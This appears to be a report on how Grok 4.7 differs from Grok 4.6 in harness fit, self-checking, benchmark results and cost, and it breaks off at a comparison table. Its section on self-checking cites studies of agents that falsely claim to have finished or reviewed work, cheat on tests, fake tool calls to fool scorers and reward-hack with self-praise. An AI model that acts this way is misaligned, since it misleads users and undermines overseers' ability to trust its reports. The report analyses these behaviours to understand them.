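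Grok 4.6's results offer some support. Its training examples came from several harnesses, and the model improved in harnesses that neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor had built. It improved on DeepSWE in the mini-swe-agent harness. On APEX-Agents, a test of office tasks that the company Mercor runs in its own harness, it scored 10.4 percentage points higher than Grok 4.5. However, SpaceXAI didn't name the harnesses it used in training, so they could have included these two. The company also hasn't said whether it trained Grok 4.7 on the same variety of harnesses.

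The clearest evidence against easy transfer comes from Anthropic's models. Ronacher investigated why newer versions of Claude were making faulty edit requests in Pi, a third-party coding harness. Claude Opus 4.8 usually wrote the correct old and new text, but added a field that Pi's edit tool doesn't have, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`. Pi rejected the request, and the model had to try again.

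The fault appeared in longer sessions, after the model had read files and worked out what was wrong, but not when Ronacher gave it a fresh request to edit a file. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the record halved the failure rate. Switching on strict tool calling, which prevents the model from writing a field that the tool doesn't have, eliminated the fault in these runs.

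If 20% of edit requests fail independently, a job with 40 successful edits will also have ten failed ones on average. The agent can recover from each, but the errors stay in its context. Strict tool calling would prevent these errors, but the model could still send a correctly formatted request to edit the wrong file.

Sonnet 5, another new Claude model, had the same fault, but the older Claude models did not. Ronacher attributes this to Anthropic now training its models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes different fields from Pi's, and Claude Code silently ignores unknown fields. A model that invented a field in training could still finish the task and get full reward, so training would not discourage it from inventing fields.

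This explanation is a hypothesis, because Anthropic hasn't published the details of its training. It fits the pattern of invented fields and the timing, since the fault first appeared in newer models. But harness training doesn't always have this effect. Ronacher found no such decline in the OpenAI Codex models available for testing, and had earlier seen Claude Opus 4.5 adapt very well to unfamiliar edit tools.

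A model doesn't always perform best in its developer's own harness. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also describes a team that moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top five by changing only the harness. In *Aftermarket Harnesses*, the investor Tunguz writes that Opus 4.7 scored higher in Cursor than in Claude Code. Familiar tools help, but another harness may give the model better information or a clearer prompt, and that can matter more.

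Harness developers can also adapt to the model. ZenML, which keeps a database of how companies use language models, describes how Cursor did this for Codex. OpenAI had trained Codex to work mostly through terminal commands, so Cursor changed the names and definitions of its tools to resemble those commands. Heule and Katz say their team spends weeks adjusting the harness when it gets early access to a new model. If a harness's developers first saw Grok 4.7 on launch day, the harness might therefore get worse results at first than a month later.

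Grok Bot training probably adds little risk of faulty edit requests in Grok 4.7. Much of Grok Bot's work involves browsers, email and documents, so this training may have had little effect on how the model edits code. Habits about when to involve the user could cause more trouble. Grok Bot's users hand over a job and expect to hear back when it is finished or needs their approval, while a programmer may want to discuss a change before the agent makes it. A model with strong Grok Bot habits might do too much without consulting the programmer unless the harness included an instruction to stop.

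A company that already uses Grok 4.6 could compare it with Grok 4.7 by running both on the same tasks in its own harness, at the same reasoning effort, and counting the rejected tool calls, unnecessary questions and finished jobs. SpaceXAI hasn't published such a comparison. In its launch post, it gives one score per model on each benchmark and doesn't name the harness used.

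## Evaluating progress and reviewing output

A tool result helps an agent only if the model judges it correctly. During a long job, the model has to decide whether the work is going well enough to continue and, at the end, whether it is ready for the user.

### During the job and at the end

Suppose the owner of twelve cafés asks an agent to combine last year's monthly sales files into one spreadsheet and write a one-page summary naming the café that grew the most. Partway through, the agent finds that the March file covers only eleven cafés. It could continue without the missing figures, look for them elsewhere, ask the owner or stop. The purpose of *progress evaluation* is to choose among these options.

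*Output review* happens after the spreadsheet and summary are finished. The agent compares them with the owner's request and decides whether to deliver them, fix them or deliver them with a warning. It might find that every total is right but the summary is two pages long.

An agent can be good at evaluating its progress and bad at reviewing its output, or the reverse. It might handle the missing café sensibly and still hand over two pages. Or it might import every file wrongly for three hours and discover this only in a careful final review, when fixing it means starting again.

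Poor progress evaluation can make an agent stop too early or carry on too long. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports both errors. GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failed attempts and assigned a main cause to each. It attributed 40 failures to stopping too early and 165 to running out of time. The agents didn't know their time limits, which ranged from two to ten hours, so some of the timeouts may reflect bad luck with pacing. Still, a model that only works longer would address the less common of the two problems.

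Some agents in the study got stuck and didn't change course. One made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, agents passed 41.9% of the attempts with the shortest runs of repeated calls and 3.2% of those with the longest. Hard tasks probably cause both the repetition and the failure, so these figures don't prove that changing course would have led to success. But it would at least have spared the agent that made 877 identical calls several hundred useless ones.

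### Checking against the world and rereading

The café agent could check its yearly total by running code that adds up the original files again. The result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. The agent could also reread the summary and judge whether its own writing looks right. Rereading can catch a missing section or a sentence that contradicts the table, but it adds no new evidence.

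Tests that the model wrote itself fall in between. The computer runs them, but the model chose the expected answers. Suppose the owner subtracts refunds from sales, but the model ignores refunds. If its test ignores them too, the test passes even though the total is wrong. Such tests can catch differences between what the model intended and what it did, but not mistakes in what it intended.

An agent can check parts of a legal memo against outside sources, even though there is no test to run. If the memo advises a client on ending a lease early, the agent can open each cited case, confirm the quotations and compare the memo's dates with the lease. Whether the argument would persuade a judge is a matter of opinion, so the agent can only reread it or give it to another reader. A claim that a model "checked" a memo could mean either kind of review.

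Output review is hardest when the agent has correctly answered a misread request. Suppose the agent names the café with the largest percentage growth, but the owner meant growth in money. Every formula is right and every total matches the source files, but the work still fails output review as defined here, because the standard is the owner's request, not the agent's plan. The agent would probably pass it anyway, since a model that misread the request at the start is likely to read it the same way at the end, and nothing in the spreadsheet could reveal the error. The agent's best chance of avoiding the error was to notice the ambiguity early and ask, or to state its interpretation in the summary so that the owner could object.

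### The 297 optimisations

SpaceXAI's most concrete example of self-evaluation is the five-hour run in which an early version of Grok 4.6 tried 297 optimisations. SpaceXAI let the agent experiment freely but required it to verify a speed-up of the whole system before it opened a pull request (a formal proposal to change the code).

The agent used both kinds of self-evaluation in this run. It evaluated its progress when it dropped a weak candidate and moved to the next, and it reviewed its output when it verified the gain before opening a pull request. It also had external evidence, because it measured the speed of a real system.

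Several of the discarded candidate changes had passed microbenchmarks, which time one small piece of code on its own. A piece of code can run twice as fast without speeding up the system, for example if the system spends most of its time waiting for something else. The agent discarded these changes despite their favourable results, which is the best evidence in the example that the checking was real.

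But SpaceXAI had told the agent to verify its gains, so the run doesn't show that the model would check its work unprompted. Speed is also unusually easy to measure, so success here is little evidence of how the model would review a memo. SpaceXAI doesn't say how many of the roughly 290 rejected ideas would have worked, or why only three of the seven pull requests had gone into production. Engineers may have found the other four faulty, which would mean that most of the work that passed the agent's review was bad, or the changes may still have been waiting for tests, in which case the review might have been perfect.

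Measurement noise is also a problem when an agent tries so many ideas. A typical change in production gave a speed-up of about 1% or less, and timings of a busy system can easily vary by that much. If one useless change in 50 appeared to help by chance, 290 useless changes would produce about six false gains. The agent could guard against this by repeating each promising measurement, but SpaceXAI doesn't describe how it measured the speed-ups.

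In the launch post for Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI describes no equivalent run.

SpaceXAI could adapt its InferenceEval test to measure how much models gain from checking their work. In this test, an agent changes SpaceXAI's serving software, and hidden tests score the result. SpaceXAI deliberately prevents the agent from verifying its results as it works. Grok 4.6 scored 46.9% under these conditions and Grok 4.5 scored 41.3%. If SpaceXAI ran the same tasks with verification allowed, the difference between each model's two scores would show how much it gains from checking.

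### How much a review can add

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, 60 of them correct, and its review wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones, so 54 pass. The value of the review depends on how many of the 40 incorrect drafts it catches. If it catches 70%, 12 incorrect drafts pass, and 54 of the 66 accepted drafts, or 82%, are correct. If it catches 20%, 32 incorrect drafts pass, and 63% of the accepted drafts are correct.

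| Drafts that are right | Review | Good drafts accepted, per 100 | Bad drafts accepted, per 100 | Accepted work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 60% | Catches 70% of bad drafts | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 60% | Catches 20% of bad drafts | 54 | 32 | 63% |
| 80% | Catches 20% of bad drafts | 72 | 16 | 82% |

In general, if a share *p* of drafts is right, and the review rejects a share *f* of good drafts and catches a share *c* of bad ones, the share of accepted work that is right is

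*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

The review helps only when *c* is larger than *f*. When the two are equal, it rejects good and bad drafts at the same rate, so the accepted work is no better than the drafts.

In the last row of the table, a model with better drafts and a weak review gets the same result as one with worse drafts and a strong review. Grok 4.7's higher scores could therefore come from better drafts alone.

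Reviews also use tokens. The strong review rejects 34 drafts in 100, so an agent that started again after each rejection would write about 1.5 drafts per job. More careful checking could be one reason Grok 4.7 uses more tokens than Grok 4.6, though wordiness would also increase token use.

Repeated attempts also give a flawed review more chances to pass a bad draft. If the model can't do a job at all, every draft is bad, and a review that catches 70% of bad drafts has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of passing at least one in five attempts. To avoid delivering bad work on such jobs, an agent that works longer needs either a better review or to be willing to give up.

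### The case for self-checking

The argument that self-checking makes a model more reliable rests on three premises:

1. Checking work is easier than producing it.
2. The checker's mistakes differ from the producer's.
3. The model acts on what it finds.

A review catches few bad drafts if checking is hard or if the checker repeats the producer's mistakes, and catching a bad draft doesn't help if the model delivers it anyway.

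### Is checking easier than producing?

Early research on language models found that they were poor judges of their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, without outside help. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

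On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer. When it did change one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse, so reviewing its answers lowered its overall accuracy.

The researchers also used the answer key to let the models revise only their wrong answers. GPT-3.5's score in mathematics then rose to 84.3% and GPT-4's to 97.5%. This setup can't lower a score, because the models never revise right answers. But it shows that they could fix some of their mistakes once an external check had identified which answers were wrong.

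Some of the gains that earlier researchers credited to self-correction came from clearer instructions. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study reported that review raised the score from 44 to 67. Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt and scored 81.8 without review, and adding review lowered the score to 75.1. Writing "growth in money" in the café owner's request would likewise help more than any amount of rereading by the agent.

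These results are dated because they come from 2023 models that had no tools in the experiments and, unlike Grok 4.7, did not reason at length before answering. The distinction between judging an answer and having outside evidence about it still matters, because a coding agent can often get such evidence by running a test.

Even with tools, checking large software can take a lot of work. One SWE-Marathon task asks agents to rebuild a programming tool for Java, and the benchmark scores the result against the original with 68,186 tests. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate from 2000 that testing takes up more than half of industrial software budgets. Most of their tasks give the agent some visible tests to use as it works, but stricter hidden tests decide the final score. An agent that passes the visible tests therefore still has to work out what else could be wrong.

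The analysis of failed attempts found some sign of inadequate validation in 524 of the 526. That number is less informative than it looks, since nearly every agent that submits faulty work has failed to find the fault. GPT-5.5 named poor self-verification as the main cause in only 21 cases, or 4%. Far more often, the agent ran out of time or wrote code that didn't work, and it's unclear how many of those agents could have fixed a fault if they had found it.

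Checking work is easier than producing it when somebody else has supplied the standard, such as a test suite, a set of source files or a clock. When the model has to work out the standard itself, as in a legal argument, checking the draft may require most of the skill needed to write it.

### Does the checker make different mistakes?

Suppose half of the bad drafts contain slips, such as a mistyped formula, and half rest on a misunderstanding. If the model's review catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings, it catches half of the bad drafts. If 60% of drafts are right at the start, as before, 73% of the accepted work is right. A more careful review of the same work would catch more slips but few more misunderstandings.

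A second agent might help, and Deutscher reported that Grok Bot's harness lets agents verify each other's output. But if every agent runs on Grok 4.7, they share any gaps the model has. Huang and colleagues tested a version of this by having copies of one model debate mathematics problems. The copies scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate and nine responses, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%. Debate did better than a single answer, but the benefit seems to have come from having several attempts to choose from, not from the debate itself.

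An agent with tools can do more than debate, because a separate reviewer can open the source files and start without the producer's mistaken reasoning in its context. The evidence on using separate agents this way is mixed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked models to review sets of files, and in one experiment required some of them to divide the work among several agents. This raised the share of reviews that covered every file, but it did not make the final reports more trustworthy. When a review was still incomplete, the report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment covered Claude and GPT models, not Grok.

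How a model checks work can matter as much as which model does the checking. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra agents' reports on their work and records of what the agents had done. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it scored about 80% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. They then built a detector on the same model that compares each claim with the record and looks for known kinds of error, and it scored 93%.

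This suggests that a model can find many false statements if it has the full record and a specific procedure. A general look over the work before delivery would probably catch fewer.

### Does the model act on what it finds?

The file-review study by Smyth and colleagues is especially relevant because it included Grok 4.6, running in Grok Build. They gave agents five realistic jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

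An agent can check its coverage by comparing the list of files with its own tool calls, which is far easier than reviewing the files. But Grok 4.6 covered every file in only 18 of its 100 runs. Of the other 82 runs, it reported the gap in 20, didn't mention it in 54 and falsely claimed full coverage in 8.

Among the twelve models, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of explicitly false claims of full coverage, at 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it most often failed to state whether the review was complete, at 66%. Claude Fable 5 almost never omitted this, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews. A user who relied on either model's report would often have believed that the review was complete when it wasn't.

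Each job also contained planted defects. Across all the models, the share of defects missed was 58% in runs where the model falsely claimed full coverage, 42% in runs where it didn't mention that its coverage was incomplete, and 32% in runs where it covered every file.

These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the files hard to review thoroughly, after simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results also don't show what went wrong inside the agent. When Grok 4.6 did not mention unread files, it might have detected them and continued, or never compared its work with the list.

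In some cases an agent has clearly noticed the problem. In one job from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception in AI agents, a security procedure requires independent verification before the agent can mark stolen or outdated credentials as revoked. An added instruction urges the agent to proceed and report success. The agent recognised the conflict but still reported the job complete. Across all three of the benchmark's kinds of task, agents deceived more often under such instructions than under neutral ones.

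*DecepEval* also describes an agent that, during a long aviation safety task, learned facts that invalidated one of its earlier conclusions. It updated its understanding of the facts but kept the conclusion, apparently because so much of its later work and expected reward depended on it. An agent many hours into a job may have to redo a lot of work to fix a serious mistake from the first hour, and it can easily explain the mistake away instead.

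False reports are also common outside benchmarks. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of agent time.

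In one example, a user reported that an application couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and assured the user that they would now exist when needed. The user restarted the application and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user complained. Its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent could have found this before reporting success by running the application once.

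### How training can teach checking or only its appearance

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work without directly rewarding the checks. Suppose that in the café job, attempts with a real review produce the right spreadsheet 82% of the time, and attempts without one do so 60% of the time. If a program scores each spreadsheet against the correct totals, attempts with a review get higher rewards on average. Over many rounds of training, the model becomes more likely to review its work.

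Now suppose the scorer is another model that reads only the agent's summary. It approves 90% of summaries that include the sentence "I checked every total against the source files" and 70% of those that don't. The sentence raises the agent's chance of approval by 20 percentage points whether or not the agent checked anything. Since checking uses tokens and doesn't make approval any more likely, training would favour writing the sentence without checking. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way that its developers didn't intend.

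Researchers have seen close equivalents. Yang and colleagues describe an assistant from the SALMON project that began calling its answers helpful or perfect within the answers themselves. Its developers stopped this by adding a principle against judging its own performance. In the Qwen-AgentWorld project, a model learning to predict what tools would return began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge model but did not make the predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and that OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

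An agent can also try to cheat on the tests. Desai and colleagues found that agents took some step towards cheating in 13.8% of 1,300 attempts, and submitted work containing a clear bypass of the tests in 10.2%. Hidden tests and other safeguards caught all 132 bypasses, so none earned a passing score. The count excludes any cheating that left no trace. The rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, so training models to do long tasks doesn't inevitably produce reward hacking on this scale. If developers train a model with weaker tests, some bypasses are likely to succeed, and the training will make them more common.

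False reports could arise even if the scorer cannot be fooled. Smyth and colleagues note that if training tasks are easy enough, the model may always do what it says it did. Training then doesn't teach it to prefer doing the work over claiming to have done it, because both always happen together. The difference would appear only later, on a job so long or tedious that claiming to have finished takes much less effort than finishing. The researchers did not test whether this or reward hacking explains their results.

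Developers can reduce the problem by letting the scorer read the full trajectory, so it can confirm that the agent opened the source files. Some agents have tried to defeat this check too. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. The evaluation group METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A scorer therefore needs a record that the agent can't alter.

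Another approach is to reward models for admitting failure, which OpenAI did by giving them tasks that were impossible to complete. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet they gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete file reviews. The training may have worked on impossible tasks, but it evidently didn't carry over to tasks that the models could have finished and didn't.

SpaceXAI said it used "human and synthetic reward signals" for Grok 4.6 but did not explain how it scored reports of success. The company is evidently aware of reward hacking, since it lists diagnosing it in training runs among its engineers' common tasks. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes a benchmark called FalseClaimBench, but the Grok 4.6 card has no section under that name.

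SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 for longer on harder tasks, which could have strengthened either a habit of checking its work or a habit of claiming to have checked. When a task takes many hours, catching an early mistake brings a larger reward, but falsely claiming to have finished also saves far more effort. If the scoring reliably caught false claims, the training should have made Grok 4.7 better at checking its work. If the scoring often missed them, the model may have become better at sounding as though it had checked, and staff who judged it mainly by its reports could still have thought it had become more careful.

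## How Grok 4.7's results differ from Grok 4.6's

Most of the evidence that Grok 4.7 does better work than Grok 4.6 comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a set method. SpaceXAI published scores for both models on eight benchmarks in its launch post, and Grok 4.7 scored higher on all of them. The size of the improvement is less certain, mainly because Grok 4.7 ran at a higher reasoning effort on most of the tests.

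### What the benchmarks ask

Three of the eight benchmarks test coding and terminal work. CursorBench tests agents on the kind of work programmers do in Cursor, such as following a plain English instruction that involves several files and then fixing whatever breaks. DeepSWE, by the company Datacurve, tests whether a model can make a substantial software change from start to finish, and the score is the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line in an isolated environment on hard tasks from fields such as machine learning, security and media, and the score is the share of tasks completed.

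AA-Briefcase tests office work. The agent gets a folder of files and no internet access, and must produce documents such as spreadsheets, memos and financial models. Artificial Analysis checks the results against a list of requirements and compares different models' work side by side on analysis and presentation. It combines these judgments into an Elo rating, as in chess. GDPval covers similar work across many occupations, and Artificial Analysis rates models on it by comparing pairs of answers.

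Grok 4.7 passed 19.6% of tasks on the Legal Agent Benchmark, up from 15.8% for Grok 4.6. In this test from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, an agent reads a client's files and drafts a piece of legal work. The draft passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist, which keeps scores very low. If a checklist had 20 independent items, a model that met each one 91.2% of the time would pass 15.8% of tasks, and raising that rate to 92.2% would be enough to reach Grok 4.7's score. So a model that fails four legal tasks in five may still get most of each one right, although a lawyer would have to find the part that is wrong.

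EEBench asks for circuits and other hardware designs, and scores whether they are physically correct and would work. HealthBench Professional tests clinical reasoning.

According to SpaceXAI's August model card, outside companies ran most of these tests on Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI doesn't say in its September post who ran them on Grok 4.7. Grok 4.6's legal and electrical engineering scores are the same in both documents, so SpaceXAI probably reused the outside companies' results for that model.

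### The scores

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 (high) | Grok 4.7 (xhigh, except DeepSWE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 5.9 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% (high) | 5.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 38.0% | 17.7 points |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1,546 | 1,657 | 111 Elo points |
| GDPval | 1,605 | 1,695 | 90 Elo points |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 19.6% | 3.8 points |
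| EEBench | 53.0% | 64.0% | 11.0 points |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.5% | 56.7% | 8.2 points |

Only the differences between Elo ratings have a meaning. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. If Artificial Analysis uses this scale, the 111-point gap on AA-Briefcase means that Grok 4.7 should win about 65% of the time, and the 90-point gap on GDPval means about 63%. A manager who gave both models the same assignment would therefore still get the better result from Grok 4.6 about one time in three. On AA-Briefcase the conversion is loose, because the rating includes the checklist as well as the side-by-side judgments.

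SpaceXAI doesn't give margins of error or the number of tasks for these scores. For the three benchmarks with a simple pass rate, the table's figures are enough to work out how many attempts per model would make the gap two standard errors, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation. Terminal-Bench would need about 50 attempts, DeepSWE about 510 and the legal benchmark about 800. The real requirement is probably somewhat lower because both models do the same tasks. The Terminal-Bench gain is very likely real, but the legal gain could easily be due to chance.

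SpaceXAI reported a DeepSWE score of 65.9% for Grok 4.6 in August and 65.2% in September, using the same benchmark version and effort level. The difference gives a rough idea of how much a score can vary when the model hasn't changed. Scores on the legal benchmark may vary more. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.3% in August, and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 6.7% in September. Fable 5.1 may be worse at legal work, or it may only have missed one more item on a few checklists.

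Grok 4.7 is unlikely to have scored higher on all eight benchmarks by chance. But SpaceXAI chose which eight to publish, and it had reported many more for Grok 4.6 six weeks earlier. The most important omission from the launch post is SWE-Marathon, which tests very long software projects. Grok 4.6 scored 31.9% on it, one of its weaker results, against 50.0% for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark would have been a natural place to show the benefit of Grok 4.7's training on long problems. SpaceXAI may have left it out because it didn't have a result in time or because it didn't like the result.

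### How much comes from the effort setting

Both models use high effort by default, but nearly all the scores in the launch table require xhigh. A developer who switches from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 without changing settings therefore shouldn't expect those scores.

For a few tests, SpaceXAI has also published what Grok 4.6 scores at xhigh:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 at high | Grok 4.6 at xhigh | Gain |
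|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 69.9% | 70.8% | 0.9 points |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.9% | 67.0% | 1.1 points |
| CADBench (mechanical design) | 87.8% | 88.4% | 0.6 points |
| EEBench | 53.0% | 60.0% | 7.0 points |

On EEBench, the extra effort explains most of the apparent improvement. With both models at xhigh, Grok 4.7 leads by 4 points instead of 11. This comparison assumes that SpaceXAI used the same version of the test in both months. It almost certainly did, because the scores for Grok 4.6 at high and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are identical to the decimal.

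Coding seems to benefit much less from extra effort. Going from high to xhigh removed about 3% of Grok 4.6's failures on both CursorBench 3.2 and DeepSWE. The same reduction on CursorBench 4.0, where Grok 4.6 fails about 60% of the time, would raise its score by a little under 2 points, and Grok 4.7 would still lead by about 4. But version 4.0 has longer tasks, so extra effort could matter more there.

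DeepSWE is the fairest comparison in the launch post because both models ran at high effort. Grok 4.7 scored 71.0%, which also beats Grok 4.6's 67.0% at xhigh, so the effort setting can't explain that gain.

SpaceXAI hasn't published scores for Grok 4.6 at xhigh on Terminal-Bench 4.0, AA-Briefcase v1.1 or the legal benchmark. Terminal-Bench matters most of the three, because it has the largest gain and SpaceXAI labels it "multi-hour" work. Even if xhigh helped Grok 4.6 as much on Terminal-Bench as it did on EEBench, Grok 4.7 would lead by more than 10 points.

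Older scores can't fill these gaps, because benchmark developers change the tasks between versions. Grok 4.6 at high scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 26.0% on version 3.0 and 20.3% on version 4.0. Its GDPval rating was 1,753 in August and 1,605 in September. Comparing Grok 4.7's September rating of 1,695 with the August figure would make the new model look worse.

### Tokens, price and cost per task

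Both models cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, with stored, or cached, input at $0.50 per million.

The figures on token use and cost per task come from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combined ten benchmarks when Grok 4.7 came out. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports the token counts, and Digital Matters reports the costs.

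| Average per index task | Grok 4.6 (high) | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 36,000 | 81,000 |
| Cost of output at $6 per million | $0.22 | $0.49 |
| Total cost | $1.86 | $3.74 |
| Remainder, spent on input | $1.64 | $3.25 |
| Input tokens, if all were cached | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Input tokens, if none were cached | 0.8 million | 1.6 million |

At these prices, the additional output tokens account for only $0.27 of the $1.88 increase in cost, although Digital Matters attributes the increase to them. Even if every request passed 200,000 tokens, where the prices double, output would make up only about a quarter of Grok 4.7's bill. Input accounts for nearly all of the cost because the harness resends the whole record at every step.

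Output still affects the bill indirectly, since much of what the model writes is added to the record and becomes input on later steps. Extra steps have an even stronger effect. If each step adds the same amount to the record, total input grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so taking about 40% more steps doubles it. The doubled cost could therefore come from a fairly modest increase in the number of actions Grok 4.7 takes.

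A later test of Grok 4.6 shows the same pattern. When Artificial Analysis ran the model at xhigh on version 5.0.2 of its index, it used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens, or about 57 input tokens for each output token. Output was between 5% and 17% of the bill, depending on how much of the input was cached.

The new model and the higher effort setting contributed about equally to the increase in cost per task. At high effort, Grok 4.7 costs $2.73 per task, about 47% more than Grok 4.6. Raising the effort to xhigh adds another dollar.

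Writing 36,000 tokens would take about 8 minutes at 78 tokens a second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Grok 4.6, and writing 81,000 would take about 17. SpaceXAI also sells a fast variant that writes twice as quickly for twice the price, but Digital Matters reports that it is available only in Cursor and Grok Build.

Whether Grok 4.7 is worth the extra cost depends on how many more tasks it completes. If costs rose on every benchmark as they did on the index, Grok 4.7 at xhigh would cost about 7% more per completed task than Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, where it completes nearly twice as many tasks, and 75% more on CursorBench. On DeepSWE, with both models at high, it would cost 35% more per completed task. A company with plenty of easy work might reasonably keep Grok 4.6 for that work and use Grok 4.7 only for jobs that Grok 4.6 can't do.

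Cross makes a similar calculation for legal work and reaches a more alarming result. At a success rate of 19.6%, a user would need about five runs, each using 81,000 output tokens, to get one success. But 81,000 is the average for the whole index, and legal tasks may use more or fewer. The calculation also treats every task as equally hard. If Grok 4.7 always passed the same fifth of the tasks and failed the rest, extra runs would make no difference. Someone would also have to read all five drafts to find the good one.

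### Knowledge and wrong answers

Artificial Analysis also tests factual knowledge with the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which lets a model decline to answer questions. According to Cross, Grok 4.7 answered 47% correctly and Grok 4.6 answered 48%. Grok 4.7's "hallucination rate" was 29%, down from 34%.

On this benchmark, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Cross misreads it as meaning that Grok 4.7 produces false information nearly one time in three. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.7 would get 47 right, get 15 wrong and decline to answer about 38. Grok 4.6 would get 48 right, get 18 wrong and decline to answer about 34.

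Grok 4.7 is slightly better than Grok 4.6 at recognising when it doesn't know something. This is related to evaluating its own work, but recalling facts in one go is very different from noticing a mistake halfway through a long job. A test of separate factual questions also can't show whether the model loses consistency over long chains of reasoning, although Cross treats the 47% accuracy as a sign that it does.

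### Where the improvement comes from

Grok 4.7's larger base model, longer training, extra tokens and better self-checking could all have contributed to its higher scores. The published results rule out only the simplest explanations.

Higher effort explains most of the EEBench gain and probably a small part of the coding gains. But the same effort setting doesn't give both models the same budget, so some of Grok 4.7's lead on DeepSWE may come from doing more work per task. That extra work could include checking, or it could be only reading files and writing code.

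The larger base model doesn't seem to have added factual knowledge, since accuracy on AA-Omniscience hardly changed. It could still have improved reasoning or coding.

Training alone could explain gains of this size. Without a new base model, Grok 4.6 scored 11.9 points higher than Grok 4.5 on DeepSWE and raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 15.7% to 26.0%. Grok 4.7's longer training run therefore plausibly caused much of its improvement, but the larger base model may also have made that training more effective.

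To separate these causes, SpaceXAI would have to run an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system at a time. It would train both base models with both training methods and test all four combinations with the same limit on tokens. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Grok 4.6's training | Grok 4.7's training |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6's base model | 65% | 68% |
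| Grok 4.7's base model | 67% | 71% |

In this example, the new training adds 3 points to the smaller base model and 4 to the larger one. Switching to the larger base adds 2 points under the old training and 3 under the new. Repeating the test with different token limits would show how much extra tokens add. Training a large model two more times is very expensive, so a developer would probably make the comparison with smaller models and hope the pattern held for larger ones.

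Researchers could measure self-checking without any new training by saving a copy of the agent's work after every edit and later scoring all the copies with hidden tests. Suppose Grok 4.6's first complete version passed on 60 tasks out of 100 and its final version on 64, while Grok 4.7's figures were 66 and 71. Grok 4.7 would lead by 6 points at the first complete version and by 7 at the end, so better final checking could explain at most one point of its final lead. The earlier copies would help show whether the model had caught mistakes along the way, and they would show how often a late change broke something that had worked.

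Outside developers can test whether extra tokens explain all of Grok 4.7's gains over Grok 4.6 by running both models on the same tasks at all four effort levels and plotting the scores against the tokens used. If Grok 4.7 scored higher with the same number of tokens, something else must also contribute. Testing 100 tasks would take 800 runs and cost about $2,000, at an average of $2.50 per run.

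### Grok 4.7 and its rivals

SpaceXAI's own launch figures show that Grok 4.7 fell short of Musk's August prediction, reported in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), that it would "exceed all current models".

| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
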